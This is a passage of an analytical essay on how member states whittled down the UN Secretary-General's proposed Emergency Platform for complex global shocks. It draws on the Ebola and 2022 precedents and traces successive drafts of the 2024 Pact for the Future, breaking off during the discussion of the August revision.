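# Member states' resistance to the Secretary-General's proposals at the 2024 UN Summit of the Future

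## What a Secretary-General can do alone and what needs the member states

Heads of state and government met at the United Nations in New York in September 2024 for the Summit of the Future. On 22 September the General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted the non-binding Pact for the Future. Between 2021 and 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked the states for authority, granted in advance, to convene governments, agencies and banks automatically in a severe global crisis. In the Pact, the states only asked him to "consider approaches" to such crises "within existing authorities".

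Guterres called this proposal the Emergency Platform and introduced it in Our Common Agenda, a report he published in September 2021. In 2023, his office set up the Futures Lab, another idea from the report, as a network and team for studying future risks. The report's proposal for measures of progress to complement gross domestic product went first to a group of experts and then to a negotiation among states. An obvious explanation for the loss of the Emergency Platform is that governments dislike giving authority to the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, headed by the Secretary-General. How much this explains depends on how much authority the Secretary-General already had. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, which contains the wording states agreed on, requires Guterres to act within existing authorities but does not list them.

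### The Charter and its limits

*Chapter XV* of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, signed in 1945, covers the Secretary-General and the staff in five articles. Under Article 97, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General as "the chief administrative officer of the Organization" on the recommendation of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for peace and security. Article 98 adds any other functions that the Assembly, the Security Council and two other councils entrust to the office. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security. Under Article 100, neither the Secretary-General nor the staff may take instructions from a government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff under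 regulations made by the Assembly.

None of these articles mentions emergencies. Article 99 comes closest, but it only lets the Secretary-General alert the Security Council to threats to international peace and security. A financial crash or a failure of the internet would count only if the Secretary-General could plausibly present it as such a threat. Article 98 matters more here, because it allows the Assembly to give the Secretary-General a job through a resolution that doesn't bind states. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), the policy brief that sets out Guterres's proposal most fully, suggests this wording for the Pact: "Decide that the Secretary-General has a standing authority". That line would have entrusted him with a new function, but states instead asked him to consider approaches, which gave him only a study to carry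 out.

Two other provisions of the United Nations Charter limit what a Secretary-General can do. Under Article 17, the Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the member states, so a Secretary-General needs their approval for anything expensive. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures, which only the Security Council can order.

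Convening people, coordinating agencies, spending money and directing states have very different standing under the Charter, but people often conflate them when arguing about emergency powers.

A Secretary-General can invite governments, agencies, companies or experts to meet without anyone's permission, but they don't have to come. Coordinating means getting separate organisations to divide up the work and follow one plan. The Secretary-General can order the departments of the Secretariat to do this, but can only persuade the World Health Organization (WHO) and the other specialized agencies, which have their own governing bodies and budgets. Spending beyond a small allowance needs the General Assembly's approval. No Secretary-General can direct states, for instance by ordering a government to open a border or release a stock of vaccines, and Guterres did not ask for that power. He wanted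 a standing right to convene, and a duty on agencies and international banks to cooperate with him and report to him during a crisis.

### The Ebola mission of 2014

Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, showed how much a Secretary-General can do with the existing powers. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa began in December 2013. WHO declared an international health emergency, its highest level of alert, on 8 August 2014, and four days later Ban appointed a senior coordinator, David Nabarro. By mid-September WHO had counted nearly 5,000 cases, and the number was doubling about every three weeks. On 17 September Ban wrote to the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, "I have decided to establish a United Nations Mission" (United Nations, *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General*, 2014).

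The states moved fast. On 18 September the president of the UN General Assembly sent delegations a draft resolution. The same day, the Security Council adopted a resolution calling the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. The Council's resolution had over 130 co-sponsors, the most in its history, according to a WHO (2014) fact sheet. On 19 September the Assembly adopted its text, *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014). In it the states welcomed "the intention of the Secretary-General" to set up the mission, asked him to carry it out promptly and told him to report back in detail.

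It is not quite clear whether Ban or the Assembly decided to establish the Ebola mission. Lupel and Snyder (2017) write in *The Mission to Stop Ebola* that the Assembly "formally authorized" Ban to establish it. Their review, for the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, grew out of a study the institute ran with the Secretary-General's own office. But "authorized" is stronger than the Assembly's own "welcomes", and Ban had announced his decision two days earlier. It is probably best to say that Ban decided and the states could have stopped him, mainly by withholding money.

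Ban could commit only a small amount of money on his own authority. By 30 September he had committed $2 million under an Assembly rule on unforeseen expenses. That day the United Nations Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which examines spending requests for the Assembly, recommended letting him commit up to $49,943,600 through the end of December. It also noted that he had given the Assembly no estimate of the cost before it adopted the resolution. The Fifth Committee, where all member states deal with the budget, approved the money by consensus on 7 October, twenty days after the letter. The mission already had more than 50 staff in West Africa. Ban also set up a trust fund for voluntary contributions.

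The states continued their scrutiny after giving approval. In June 2015 the Fifth Committee recommended $87.8 million for the mission and Nabarro's office. In the same text, in the United Nations' *Programme budget for the biennium 2014-2015* (2015), the states recorded their "strong views" that Ban had not fully dealt with their earlier concern about its staffing structure.

The mission's coordinating role depended on the consent of the UN agencies and the affected governments. It took over from WHO as lead coordinator of the response, while WHO kept the lead on health questions. Lupel and Snyder point out that WHO does not report to the Secretary-General, so Ban could not have ordered this. He told the states that the heads of the UN agencies, funds and programmes had all agreed to work under the mission's leadership. The governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had also asked for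 help, so Ban did not need to override anyone's sovereignty. Even so, Lupel and Snyder found the mission better at giving operational direction than at coordinating its partners in the field, many of whom resented its top-down style in the first months. The mission met most of its targets for isolating patients and burying the dead safely, but so much other help arrived at the same time that Lupel and Snyder could not separate out its contribution. It closed on 31 July 2015.

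A standing authority would have spared the Secretary-General the wait for member states' permission, but that wait accounts for very little of the delay in the Ebola response. Forty days passed between WHO's declaration and Ban's letter, while the agencies disagreed about whether Ebola was a health crisis or something wider. In August, the committee that brings the main humanitarian organisations together chose to leave WHO in the lead. The states endorsed the mission two days after Ban's letter. A supporter of the Emergency Platform could fairly answer that protocols agreed beforehand might have settled who leads much sooner, and that Ban had to improvise a kind of mission the UN had never run.

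### The crisis group of 2022

In 2022, Guterres went further without asking the member states. After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February, prices of grain, fuel and fertiliser, already high, rose sharply. On 14 March, he announced a Global Crisis Response Group on Food, Energy and Finance. The group was to coordinate the worldwide response to the war's effects, according to its *Global impact of war in Ukraine on food, energy and finance systems*.

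The group had 32 members. The Deputy Secretary-General chaired a steering committee of UN agencies and international financial institutions, and a task team in the Secretariat did the analysis. Guterres also recruited six heads of state and government as volunteer "champions", including the leaders of Denmark, Germany, Indonesia and Senegal. The group produced analysis and recommendations and lobbied at a high level, but it had no power over grain exports or lending.

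An operation of this kind is cheap. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, whose head ran the task team, announced a voluntary Dutch contribution of $1.9 million over two years in *The Netherlands commits $1.9 million support to the UN Global Crisis Response* (2022). By then the team had been at work for eight months. The Ebola mission needed vehicles, aircraft and hundreds of staff and cost many times as much, so Ban had to go to the budget committee within two weeks.

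Member states endorsed Guterres's initiative ten weeks after he announced it. Ten countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa, sponsored the UN General Assembly's *State of global food insecurity* (2022), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 23 May. One paragraph welcomed the initiative, and another asked Guterres to report regularly on food insecurity and offer further options for action, including through the group. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Addressing Global Food Crisis*, Russia's delegate nevertheless dissociated his country from the paragraph on the group, saying that the group's first report had ignored the damage done by sanctions. The American delegate found some of the terms vague, and El Salvador's regretted that the sponsors had not negotiated the draft openly.

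These two cases weaken the argument that a Secretary-General needs a standing authority in order to convene. Both men acted first and got approval afterwards. Guterres knew this, having set up the 2022 group himself. In his 2023 brief, he instead complained that the UN was "often too slow to convene the right actors at the right level" and had to improvise each response. He wanted the states to make responses more predictable and to give him a firmer claim on the agencies and banks.

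In 2014 and 2022, member states could see both the crisis and the Secretary-General's proposed response before endorsing the response, and Russia could object to the part it disliked. With a standing authority, they would have approved the response before knowing what the crisis was or whose conduct the Secretary-General's analysts might criticise. A government could therefore support both earlier initiatives and reject a standing authority without contradicting itself.

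### How states write a summit text

Guterres could propose wording for the Pact but had no vote on it. In September 2022 the Assembly decided how the summit would run, and in the 2023 brief he said he had been invited "to provide inputs". Ambassadors Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia were responsible for drafting the Pact as co-facilitators, a role to which the Assembly's president appointed them on 10 October 2023. Other pairs of ambassadors handled the Pact's two annexes, on digital technology and on future generations.

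Co-facilitators write on behalf of all member states, so they collect proposals, draft a text, hear objections and revise it. Global Policy Watch's *2024 Summit of the Future* (2024), a fact sheet on the negotiations, reports that Leendertse and Gertze drew on submissions from 80 states and groups of states, and on more than 500 from other organisations. They circulated a first version, the zero draft, on 26 January 2024 and presented it three days later. Four revisions followed: Rev.1 on 14 May, Rev.2 on 17 July, Rev.3 on 27 August and Rev.4 on 13 September. Rev.4, issued nine days before the summit, had 58 numbered actions, but the Pact as adopted has 56.

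Negotiators aimed for consensus throughout, which at the UN means adoption without a vote. A government can let a text through and then disown a paragraph, as Russia did in 2022. But any state can demand a vote, and a pact on world cooperation loses much of its value if it passes over open opposition. This gives a determined minority a lot of leverage. Co-facilitators who are short of time have good reason to cut a paragraph that a few governments strongly oppose if few others strongly defend it.

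The diplomats leading a negotiation can use the silence procedure to close it. They send a draft to all delegations with a deadline, and the draft counts as agreed unless someone objects before then. An objection, known as "breaking silence", reopens at least the disputed part of the text.

Most delegations negotiate partly through groups. The largest is the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of developing countries that now has well over 77 members. It has long guarded member states' control over what the UN does. In October 2014, at the meeting where the Fifth Committee approved money for Ban's Ebola mission, Bolivia's delegate, speaking for the G77 on another item, insisted that setting the organisation's priorities "remained the sole prerogative of Member States", according to the UN press summary. The bloc evidently saw no conflict between that principle and paying for the mission.

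A smaller like-minded group overlaps with the G77 and China. When the co-facilitators presented the zero draft in January 2024, Pakistan spoke for itself and sixteen others: China, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Syria, Sri Lanka, Algeria, Egypt, Eritrea, Libya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. They complained that the draft had overlooked or diluted many of their positions, and promised extensive amendments. All of them except Russia also work within the G77 and China, so they can press a point through both groups. The line-up varies a little between statements, and sixteen states joined the group's statement on the Pact in October 2024. Membership is a poor guide to how a government will react when a Secretary-General takes the initiative in a particular crisis, since Egypt and Pakistan had sponsored the 2022 resolution that welcomed Guterres's crisis group.

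The European Union is an observer in the Assembly, where its delegation can speak for the member countries but only those countries can vote. In January 2024 the EU urged the co-facilitators to involve civil society, companies and development banks. Cuba argued nearly the opposite at the same meeting. The United States negotiates for itself. It has a veto in the Security Council and pays the largest share of the UN's regular budget, 22 per cent, the maximum for any one country.

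## 2021 to 2023: the Emergency Platform as the Secretary-General proposed it

Guterres based his case for the Emergency Platform on two crises: the Covid-19 pandemic and the worldwide surge in living costs in 2022. In both, trouble in one sector quickly spread to others. The pandemic closed schools and borders and left many governments short of money. The price rises affected food, energy and public finances at once and, by his account, over a billion people. No UN agency is responsible for such a crisis. WHO handles disease, the World Food Programme handles hunger, and the International Monetary Fund lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. In his March 2023 policy brief, Guterres called the system "too fragmented and sectoral" to cope and wrote that agencies lacked incentives to work towards a shared result.

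Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto its resolutions. Guterres did not raise the veto in his brief, but others who wanted reform did. Peter Hoffman, who teaches international affairs at The New School in New York and supports the Platform, lists political deadlock in the Council among the reasons the world responds badly to global shocks in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024). The High-Level Advisory Board (2023), a panel led by former heads of government that Guterres set up to advise on UN reform, judged that a few powerful states and their rivalries had left the Council unable to deal with major risks.

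Help also came late, and rich countries got most of it. The clearest case is COVAX, the international scheme begun in June 2020 to supply Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2023* (2023) traces its troubles. To attract rich governments, COVAX's managers let them reserve doses for half of their populations, compared with a fifth for poorer countries. Rich governments kept signing their own contracts with manufacturers anyway, and COVAX missed its 2021 target by a billion doses.

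Better coordination would not fix all of these failures, because they had different causes. Agencies with partial mandates can agree in advance on who leads, but rich governments bought vaccines first to protect their own citizens, and a UN protocol would not have changed that.

After earlier crises, states had usually repaired the part of the system that had just failed. The leaders of the Group of 20 large economies began meeting in 2008 to deal with the financial crash, and WHO set up an emergencies programme after Ebola. Guterres approved of such repairs and welcomed the talks on a pandemic treaty, but he also wanted something more general, because the next shock might come in a field where international arrangements were weak or missing, or might spread across several fields at once.

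### Paragraph 101 of Our Common Agenda

The United Nations report Our Common Agenda set out the first version of the Platform in a single paragraph, number 101. The paragraph is part of a short passage on major risks, where Guterres warned that technology, climate change and diseases from animals were making global catastrophes more likely, including some that could end humanity. In that passage he proposed both the Platform and a report every five years on future risks, which the planned Futures Lab would support.

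The Emergency Platform would start automatically in any crisis "of sufficient scale and magnitude", whatever the cause. It would not be a permanent body, but once started it would bring together national leaders, UN agencies, international financial institutions, regional organisations, companies, civil society groups and researchers.

Guterres wanted the platform to be "agnostic as to the type of crisis" because nobody knows which will come next. His examples were another pandemic, a new war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster and a technology that had escaped effective regulation. An agreement on whom to call, who leads and who lends staff could serve in both a pandemic and a cyberattack on power grids, while a detailed pandemic plan would be of little use after the cyberattack.

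The Secretary-General left almost everything else to terms of reference that nobody had yet written. These would set the criteria for starting and stopping the platform, its funding, its participants and the support they should give. He suggested some preparations, such as extra staff on call, named contacts in existing crisis bodies and regular exercises to find weaknesses. But the paragraph did not specify how bad a crisis had to be, or who would decide.

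### The design of March 2023

Guterres supplied most of the missing details eighteen months later in a policy brief on the Platform. He launched the brief, one of eleven on Our Common Agenda, on 9 March 2023, according to Elena Kosolapova of the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation that follows UN negotiations. In his speech that day, which the UN published as *Secretary-General Launches ‘Our Common Agenda’ Policy Briefs on Delivering 2030 Agenda Promises* (2023), he assured governments that they would still make the decisions.

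Guterres now called the events he had in mind "complex global shocks", meaning events that severely disrupt life for a significant proportion of the world's population and have secondary effects in several sectors. The definition excludes local and regional disasters, however terrible, and emergencies that one specialised agency can handle. He counted "at least two" such shocks so far this century, Covid-19 and the cost-of-living crisis. Hoffman adds the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009.

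Guterres kept pandemics, biological incidents, environmental disasters and cyberattacks from his 2021 list of possible future shocks. He added disruptions to the flow of goods, people or finance, a major event in outer space, and "black swans", meaning events that nobody foresaw. He no longer named a new war or a nuclear event. He didn't explain the change, but leaving them out kept the Platform further from the Security Council's responsibilities.

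To decide whether an event qualified, the Secretary-General would weigh four factors:

- Severity: how badly the crisis and its side effects hurt people, economies and the environment.
- Reach: how many people, countries or regions it affects.
- Complexity: whether the response needs several sectors and institutions to work together.
- Existing mechanisms: whether one of them could cope alone and, if so, whether a Platform could still add political support.

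Guterres mentioned measurements that might inform the judgement, such as the number of people harmed or the effect on global economic indicators, but set no thresholds for them. Hoffman therefore describes the assessment as qualitative.

Requiring a crisis to have global reach would exclude some of the worst recent emergencies. Hoffman notes that 25 million people in Sudan needed aid in 2024 and that 11 million had fled their homes within the country. He doubts that the war there would count, because its effects were more confined. Researchers at the Stimson Center, who also wanted the Platform, expected it to start only when a crisis seriously hurt rich countries as well as poor ones, so a war like the one in Ethiopia's Tigray region would probably not qualify. Developing countries had reason to wonder how often the Platform would work for them, although Guterres had presented it largely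 as a way to protect the most vulnerable.

Before convening a Platform, the Secretary-General would have to consult the president of the General Assembly, the relevant national authorities or regional organisations, and the agencies and financial institutions with a mandate in the field. He would consult the president of the Security Council "as appropriate". Under the brief, he would not need the consent of any of them, and consulting the Council's president would not put the question to its fifteen members.

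Hoffman describes the process in five stages, taken from a diagram in the brief. In the assessment stage, the Secretary-General's staff collect information on the four factors. Consultation follows. In the activation stage, a task team of technical experts assembles. The engagement stage brings in governments, banks, companies and civil society. In the last stage, delivery, political leaders press for a common response, with data and analysis from the task team, and the Platform tracks who has promised what.

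The experts would come on loan from UN agencies and other international bodies. Guterres wanted to prepare a roster of suitable people and sign agreements with their employers in advance, so that the experts could move at once. UN staff would write the detailed protocols, with steps for a range of scenarios, only after the Assembly had given its approval, so states would be granting the authority before they could see the protocols.

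Participants would have to make clear commitments, such as money, lobbying or a significant change of policy, and accept accountability for keeping them, but the brief contains no penalty for breaking them. Agencies and international financial institutions were to report to the Secretary-General while remaining fully accountable to their own governing bodies. It is hard to see how they could do both in a serious dispute. If the Secretary-General asked the World Bank to lend faster and its board refused, the Bank would follow its board.

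A Platform would last for a finite period, but the brief gives no maximum, and the Secretary-General could extend it for as long as he thought necessary. He would report regularly to the General Assembly, which would not have to vote on an extension. Hoffman and Richard Ponzio argued in a 2023 piece for the Stimson Center that the main contributors would in practice decide how long a Platform lasted. That may well be right, since an agency could withdraw its staff. The Stimson Center's own 2023 report recommended giving states more control, with an end date for each Platform and a review by the Assembly when it closed.

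The proposed funding was modest. Existing budgets would cover the initial operating costs, and agencies would then support the daily running, mostly by lending staff. Any money needed for the response itself would have to be raised. Hoffman and Ponzio stress that participation would be voluntary and that a Platform's decisions would not be legally binding on states.

Guterres ended the brief with seventeen elements that states might put in the Pact. Most describe the problem, the procedure or the limits of the Platform. Several are meant to reassure states, for example that the Platform would fully respect sovereignty and would not affect the role of any intergovernmental body. The eighth would give the Secretary-General standing authority to "automatically convene and operationalize an Emergency Platform".

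### What "automatically" meant

Paragraph 101 could be read as making the Platform automatic, so that it would start once a crisis was large enough, without anyone having to decide. In the 2023 brief, Guterres kept the word "automatic" but made the power discretionary, writing that the Secretary-General "would decide when to convene" a Platform after weighing four factors that had no numerical thresholds.

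The two statements are compatible only if "automatically" means that states, once they had granted the authority, would not have to take a new decision each time. The Secretary-General would still decide whether to convene a Platform. He could convene one in a doubtful case, or decline to convene one in a clear case because a powerful government disliked the idea.

The Stimson Center's researchers considered an automatic trigger, which would start a Platform when agreed measurements passed a set level. This would limit the Secretary-General's discretion both to start a Platform and to decline to start one. It might also correct the bias towards crises that hurt rich countries, because people in need would count equally wherever they lived. But an automatic trigger works badly for events that nobody has foreseen, which were the ones Guterres most wanted to cover. Someone has to choose the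 measurements beforehand, and those for a pandemic would miss the failure of a satellite network. Statistics also arrive late. The researchers therefore insisted that leaders must remain free to act before the threshold was reached. Under their other option, which was close to Guterres's own, the Secretary-General would decide after consultation, with the help of key measurements, and would have to explain his reasons to member states.

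Guterres and Hoffman both promised a predictable response. Rosters and protocols make the response more predictable once the Platform is activated, but a finance minister or the head of an agency still can't predict whether it will be activated, because that depends on one official's reading of the situation and on who holds the office at the time. A government that trusted Guterres might hesitate to give the same power to his successors.

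### Covid-19 from January to April 2020

If states had adopted the 2023 design before the pandemic, the Platform would most likely have started about six weeks after WHO declared an international health emergency on 30 January 2020. When WHO made that declaration, countries other than China had confirmed fewer than a hundred cases between them. At the assessment stage, Guterres's staff would have found a dangerous disease with a small reach, few effects so far outside health and travel, and a specialised agency already in charge, so the case for a Platform on the four factors would have been weak. By 11 March, when WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, the case would have been strong, because governments in Asia and Europe had closed schools and restricted movement, and stock markets were falling. An unusually bold Secretary-General could have acted in February on the basis of forecasts,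 since nothing in the brief forbids it, but would then have had to persuade many governments that were not yet worried.

Consultation would have been awkward. The "relevant national authorities" in a pandemic are nearly all the governments in the world, and the brief does not say how to choose among them. The presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly, and China held it in March 2020. China and the United States were blaming each other for the outbreak, and the Council did not meet on the pandemic until 9 April. That deadlock could not have stopped Guterres from convening a Platform, because he would not have needed a vote. Even without a Platform, though, he could have invited people to a meeting that March without a vote.

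The protocols would have helped most directly with activation. Experts from a prepared roster could have started work within days, under agreements that their agencies had already signed. The time saved may have been modest, since in 2022 Guterres announced his crisis group less than three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, without any protocols. Activation would have brought no new money, so the team would have drawn on existing budgets at the UN, whose member states often paid their dues late, as Guterres complained in Our Common Agenda.

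At the engagement stage, the Platform could have brought developing countries, lenders, shipping companies and drug manufacturers into one forum. The nearest equivalent was a video summit of Group of 20 leaders on 26 March, and most countries do not belong to that group. The Platform's forum would have been a real change, at least for governments with no seat elsewhere. But attendance would have been voluntary, and a forum on Covid-19 without the United States or China would have achieved much less.

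The Platform's limits are clearest at the delivery stage. During March and April, many governments shut their borders and restricted exports of masks, ventilators and other medical supplies. The Platform would have had no power to reopen a border or lift an export ban. Its staff could have published figures on whom each ban was hurting, and Guterres could have telephoned the leaders responsible, which he could do without the Platform. There was no vaccine to share until the end of the year, and even then the Platform would have had no claim on any doses.

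The Stimson Center's researchers are more hopeful about the vaccines. They think a Platform might have brought an earlier start to COVAX, better coordination with manufacturers and rich countries on prices, and a way to hold rich countries to the same terms as everyone else. The earlier start is plausible, since COVAX began in June and a task team working from mid-March might have saved some weeks. The other two would have needed the agreement of governments and companies that were benefiting from separate deals. A Secretary-General with a Platform could have embarrassed them more publicly, but it is difficult to say how much difference that would have made.

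The Platform would probably have been more useful outside the health response. Guterres wrote in the brief that it should complement a future pandemic treaty by dealing with the secondary effects of a pandemic. In April 2020 these included poor countries' lack of access to loans, interrupted food supplies and job losses, especially among women. Each problem had its own agency or bank, but nobody was responsible for looking at them together. A task team could have done so by early April. Governments would still have decided whether to lend or forgive debt.

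### How the proposal reached the negotiators

In a September 2020 declaration on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states' leaders promised to prepare better for crises of all kinds. They also asked Guterres for recommendations within a year, and he sent them about ninety.

Member states responded cautiously to the report. The Assembly had planned to act on a draft resolution on 11 November 2021, but several delegations proposed amendments, and its president postponed the item to allow more talks, as he explained in a letter the day before (UN General Assembly, 2021). The Assembly adopted a revised text, *Follow-up to the report of the Secretary-General entitled “Our Common Agenda”* (UN General Assembly, 2021), by consensus on 15 November. By IISD's count, 126 governments sponsored it at first and 40 more joined on the day. In the resolution, the states welcomed the "submission" of the report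 "as a basis for further consideration by Member States". They praised the report as rich and substantive but endorsed none of its proposals. They told Guterres to consult widely, and asked the Assembly's president to start a process in which governments would examine the ideas themselves.

That process ran through February and March 2022, in five two-day discussions on groups of proposals, according to IISD (2022). States and observers made more than 350 statements, according to the president's closing speech (UN General Assembly, 2022). Guterres later wrote that member states had viewed the Emergency Platform positively. He was not a neutral source, but Hoffman also reports that most states saw value in the idea, while some had reservations. According to Guterres, governments asked about the criteria for activation, the funding, the membership, the terms of reference and the scope, and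 wanted no duplication of existing bodies. Paragraph 101 had left these questions open, and he wrote the 2023 brief partly to answer them.

In *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General had hoped for a summit in September 2023, with one part of it on major risks and "agreement on an Emergency Platform". On 8 September 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 76/307, *Modalities for the Summit of the Future* (2022), which set the summit a year later than he had hoped, on 22 and 23 September 2024, with a preparatory meeting of ministers in 2023. The European Union's delegate told the Assembly that 2023 would have been the better year for the summit, according to the United Nations press summary. Delegates from Cuba, Iran, Brazil and Mexico complained that the talks on the resolution had been rushed.

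Under the same resolution, the summit would adopt a Pact for the Future, "agreed in advance by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations". Diplomats would therefore have to settle every disputed paragraph, including any on the Platform, before leaders arrived to approve the text.

Delegates already disagreed about what consensus meant. Mexico's representative warned that consensus is not the same as unanimity, a reading that would allow the Assembly to go ahead over a few objections. Cuba's representative insisted that member states must decide the outcome by consensus, and that preparations had to include everyone to produce a text that all could accept. The resolution does not define the word, and the Emergency Platform had far better prospects under Mexico's reading.

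Guterres had also counted on the High-Level Advisory Board, and had suggested in 2021 that it take the Platform into account. In its 2023 report, the Board mentioned that a proposed data hub could strengthen the Platform. For pandemics, it recommended a separate council of heads of state to exchange information and policy options across the international system. A council for pandemics alone fitted poorly with Guterres's argument that the UN should prepare for all kinds of crisis in the same way.

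On 1 September 2023 the Assembly decided, again without a vote, that the Pact would have an introduction and five chapters (IISD, 2023). The chapters would cover sustainable development and its financing; peace and security; science, technology and digital cooperation; youth and future generations; and global governance. Global shocks did not get their own chapter, so the drafters would have to put the Emergency Platform in one of these five.

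## January to September 2024: how the Emergency Platform left the text

Leendertse and Gertze's zero draft of January 2024 covered complex global shocks in the Pact's fifth chapter, on global governance, but left out the core of Guterres's proposal, a standing authority to convene a Platform automatically. Neither "standing authority" nor "automatically" appears in the draft's passage on shocks or in any later version of it.

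The co-facilitators removed the rest of the proposal in stages over the next eight months. By July they had dropped the direct request to convene platforms, and in September they dropped the platforms altogether. Hoffman reprints the passage from the zero draft and the first three revisions, and the United Nations publishes the request that states adopted.

| Draft | Task for the Secretary-General | Who approves | Limits on duration | Safeguards for sovereignty and for other UN bodies |
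|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 January | Write protocols and convene an Emergency Platform when a shock hits several regions (states only "encourage" this) | Nobody | No time limit, but not a standing body | Full respect for sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence; no effect on the role of any intergovernmental body |
| Rev.1, 14 May (Action 49) | Convene emergency platforms in future shocks; write protocols for them | Nobody, but the Secretary-General consults states on the protocols | A finite period; not a standing body | Respect for the Charter, with no separate mention of sovereignty; no effect on intergovernmental bodies or duplication of their processes |
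| Rev.2, 17 July (Action 55) | Write protocols for platforms, with criteria for starting and ending them | The Secretary-General consults states on the protocols; no named decision-maker for convening | A finite period; not a standing body | National ownership and consent; international law; no interference with UN entities, agencies or intergovernmental bodies, including the Security Council |
| Rev.3, 27 August (Action 57) | Present protocols for platforms to states | States consider the protocols; no named decision-maker for convening | A finite period; not a standing body | As in Rev.2, plus respect for the UN's humanitarian coordination; an armed conflict by itself is not a shock |
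| Rev.4, 13 September (Action 56) | Consider approaches to strengthening the UN's response | Nothing to approve; the Secretary-General consults states | None | National ownership and consent; existing authorities only; no duplication of other UN bodies' responses; respect for humanitarian coordination; an armed conflict by itself is not a shock |
| Pact, 22 September (Action 54) | As in Rev.4 | As in Rev.4 | None | As in Rev.4 |

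### January to July: from convening platforms to writing protocols

Under the zero draft, states would have encouraged Guterres to write a set of protocols and to "convene and operationalize an Emergency Platform" whenever a shock affected several regions and needed a coordinated response. This would not have given him any new power. But he had set up his crisis group in 2022 without prior permission, and encouragement from the whole membership would mainly have helped him answer any government that later asked who had authorised him. The co-facilitators did not require him to consult states about the protocols, so he could have written them alone.

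The co-facilitators did not define a shock, beyond "significant scale and severity", or limit how long a Platform could last. They were much more careful about sovereignty, and would have required both the decision to convene a Platform and its work to respect the "sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence of States". Guterres had offered much the same assurance. But he had also wanted agencies and banks to have a duty to cooperate with him, and no draft included it.

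The wording on the Platform was stronger in Rev.1, the May draft, in which states would "request" Guterres to convene emergency platforms in response to future shocks. Delegations had by then gone through the zero draft together. In the United Nations' *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future* (2024), the letter that came with Rev.1, the co-facilitators wrote that comments from all delegations had been instrumental in shaping the new draft. Opposition to the Platform that spring therefore cannot have been overwhelming.

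The Assembly ordinarily assigns work to a Secretary-General by making a request. This request covered future crises, so the Secretary-General would not have needed a new decision for each one. In substance, this was close to the standing authority Guterres had asked for.

The co-facilitators also changed "an Emergency Platform" to "emergency platforms". According to Hoffman, the lower case and the plural were meant to stress that each crisis would get its own platform and that none would be a permanent body. He adds that this might make it easier to be selective about which crises got one.

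The co-facilitators also added new limits, under which Guterres would have to consult states on the protocols and each platform would run for a finite period, though with no set maximum. Hoffman notes that they replaced the explicit promise on sovereignty with a reference to the purposes and principles of the Charter. That probably made little legal difference, since the Charter contains the rule against intervening in domestic affairs, but a government worried about intervention would have preferred the rule spelled out.

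In July the co-facilitators removed the request to convene emergency platforms. In Rev.2 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), the Secretary-General's main task is to develop protocols for platforms in consultation with states, including criteria for "triggering and phasing out" a platform. In the second paragraph of the same draft, leaders would have declared themselves "confronted by a growing range of catastrophic and existential risks".

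Rev.2 still provided for emergency platforms, but it did not specify who would convene them. Under another clause, Guterres was to ensure that "the convening of emergency platforms" did not interfere with the work of other UN bodies, which makes sense only if somebody was going to convene them. The protocols might have left the decision to the Secretary-General, given it to the Assembly, or made it depend on the countries concerned. Governments could have argued for any of these during the consultations.

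In Rev.2, the co-facilitators added two safeguards, "national ownership and consent", to the principles that would guide responses to shocks. Hoffman reads this as making explicit that nobody would impose a platform on a country. That is a fair reading, but the co-facilitators did not say whose consent was needed, or for what. If the wording meant that no UN operation could enter a country without its government's agreement, it changed nothing, because Guterres had never asked for the power to enter without consent. If every affected government had to agree before a platform could start, one government could have stopped the response to a pandemic.

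The other safeguard protected the Security Council's role in maintaining international peace and security. Even without this clause, a platform could not have overridden the Council, because states cannot amend the Charter through a non-binding pact. But the clause would have helped a permanent member argue that a platform had intruded on that role, for example by studying the economic effects of a war.

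The definition of a shock also became narrower. In Rev.1 the co-facilitators kept close to Guterres's 2023 definition, which measured a shock's reach by the share of the world's people it hurt. Rev.2 required a shock to affect a significant proportion "of countries and the global population". A disaster confined to India and China could hurt more than a third of the world's people and still fail that test, because it would involve only two countries.

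Hoffman's account of Rev.2 does not mention its most important change, the removal of the request to convene. He describes the main revision as a consolidation of the language on setting up and closing platforms into one clause. He also writes that Rev.2 "carves out greater authority for the Secretary-General to coordinate" responses, but the phrase he seems to have in mind, in which states uphold the Secretary-General's role to "coordinate the whole multilateral system", was already in Rev.1. The July wording gave Guterres less authority than the May wording.

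### August: protocols for states to consider

The co-facilitators made three substantive changes in Rev.3. First, they added that an armed conflict "does not by itself constitute a complex global shock", although it could in some cases affect several sectors. Under this wording, Russia's invasion of Ukraine would not have counted as such a shock, but the price rises that followed might have. Guterres had made a similar distinction in practice when he set up his crisis group.

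The second change was to the Secretary-General's general role in a crisis. In Rev.2 he was to coordinate the multilateral system, but states would now uphold his role to "promote the coordination of" it. Hoffman calls this a slight downgrade, which seems right. The new wording is also more accurate, since a Secretary-General cannot give the agencies orders. The co-facilitators added protection for the UN's existing coordination bodies and its mandated role in coordinating the response to humanitarian emergencies.

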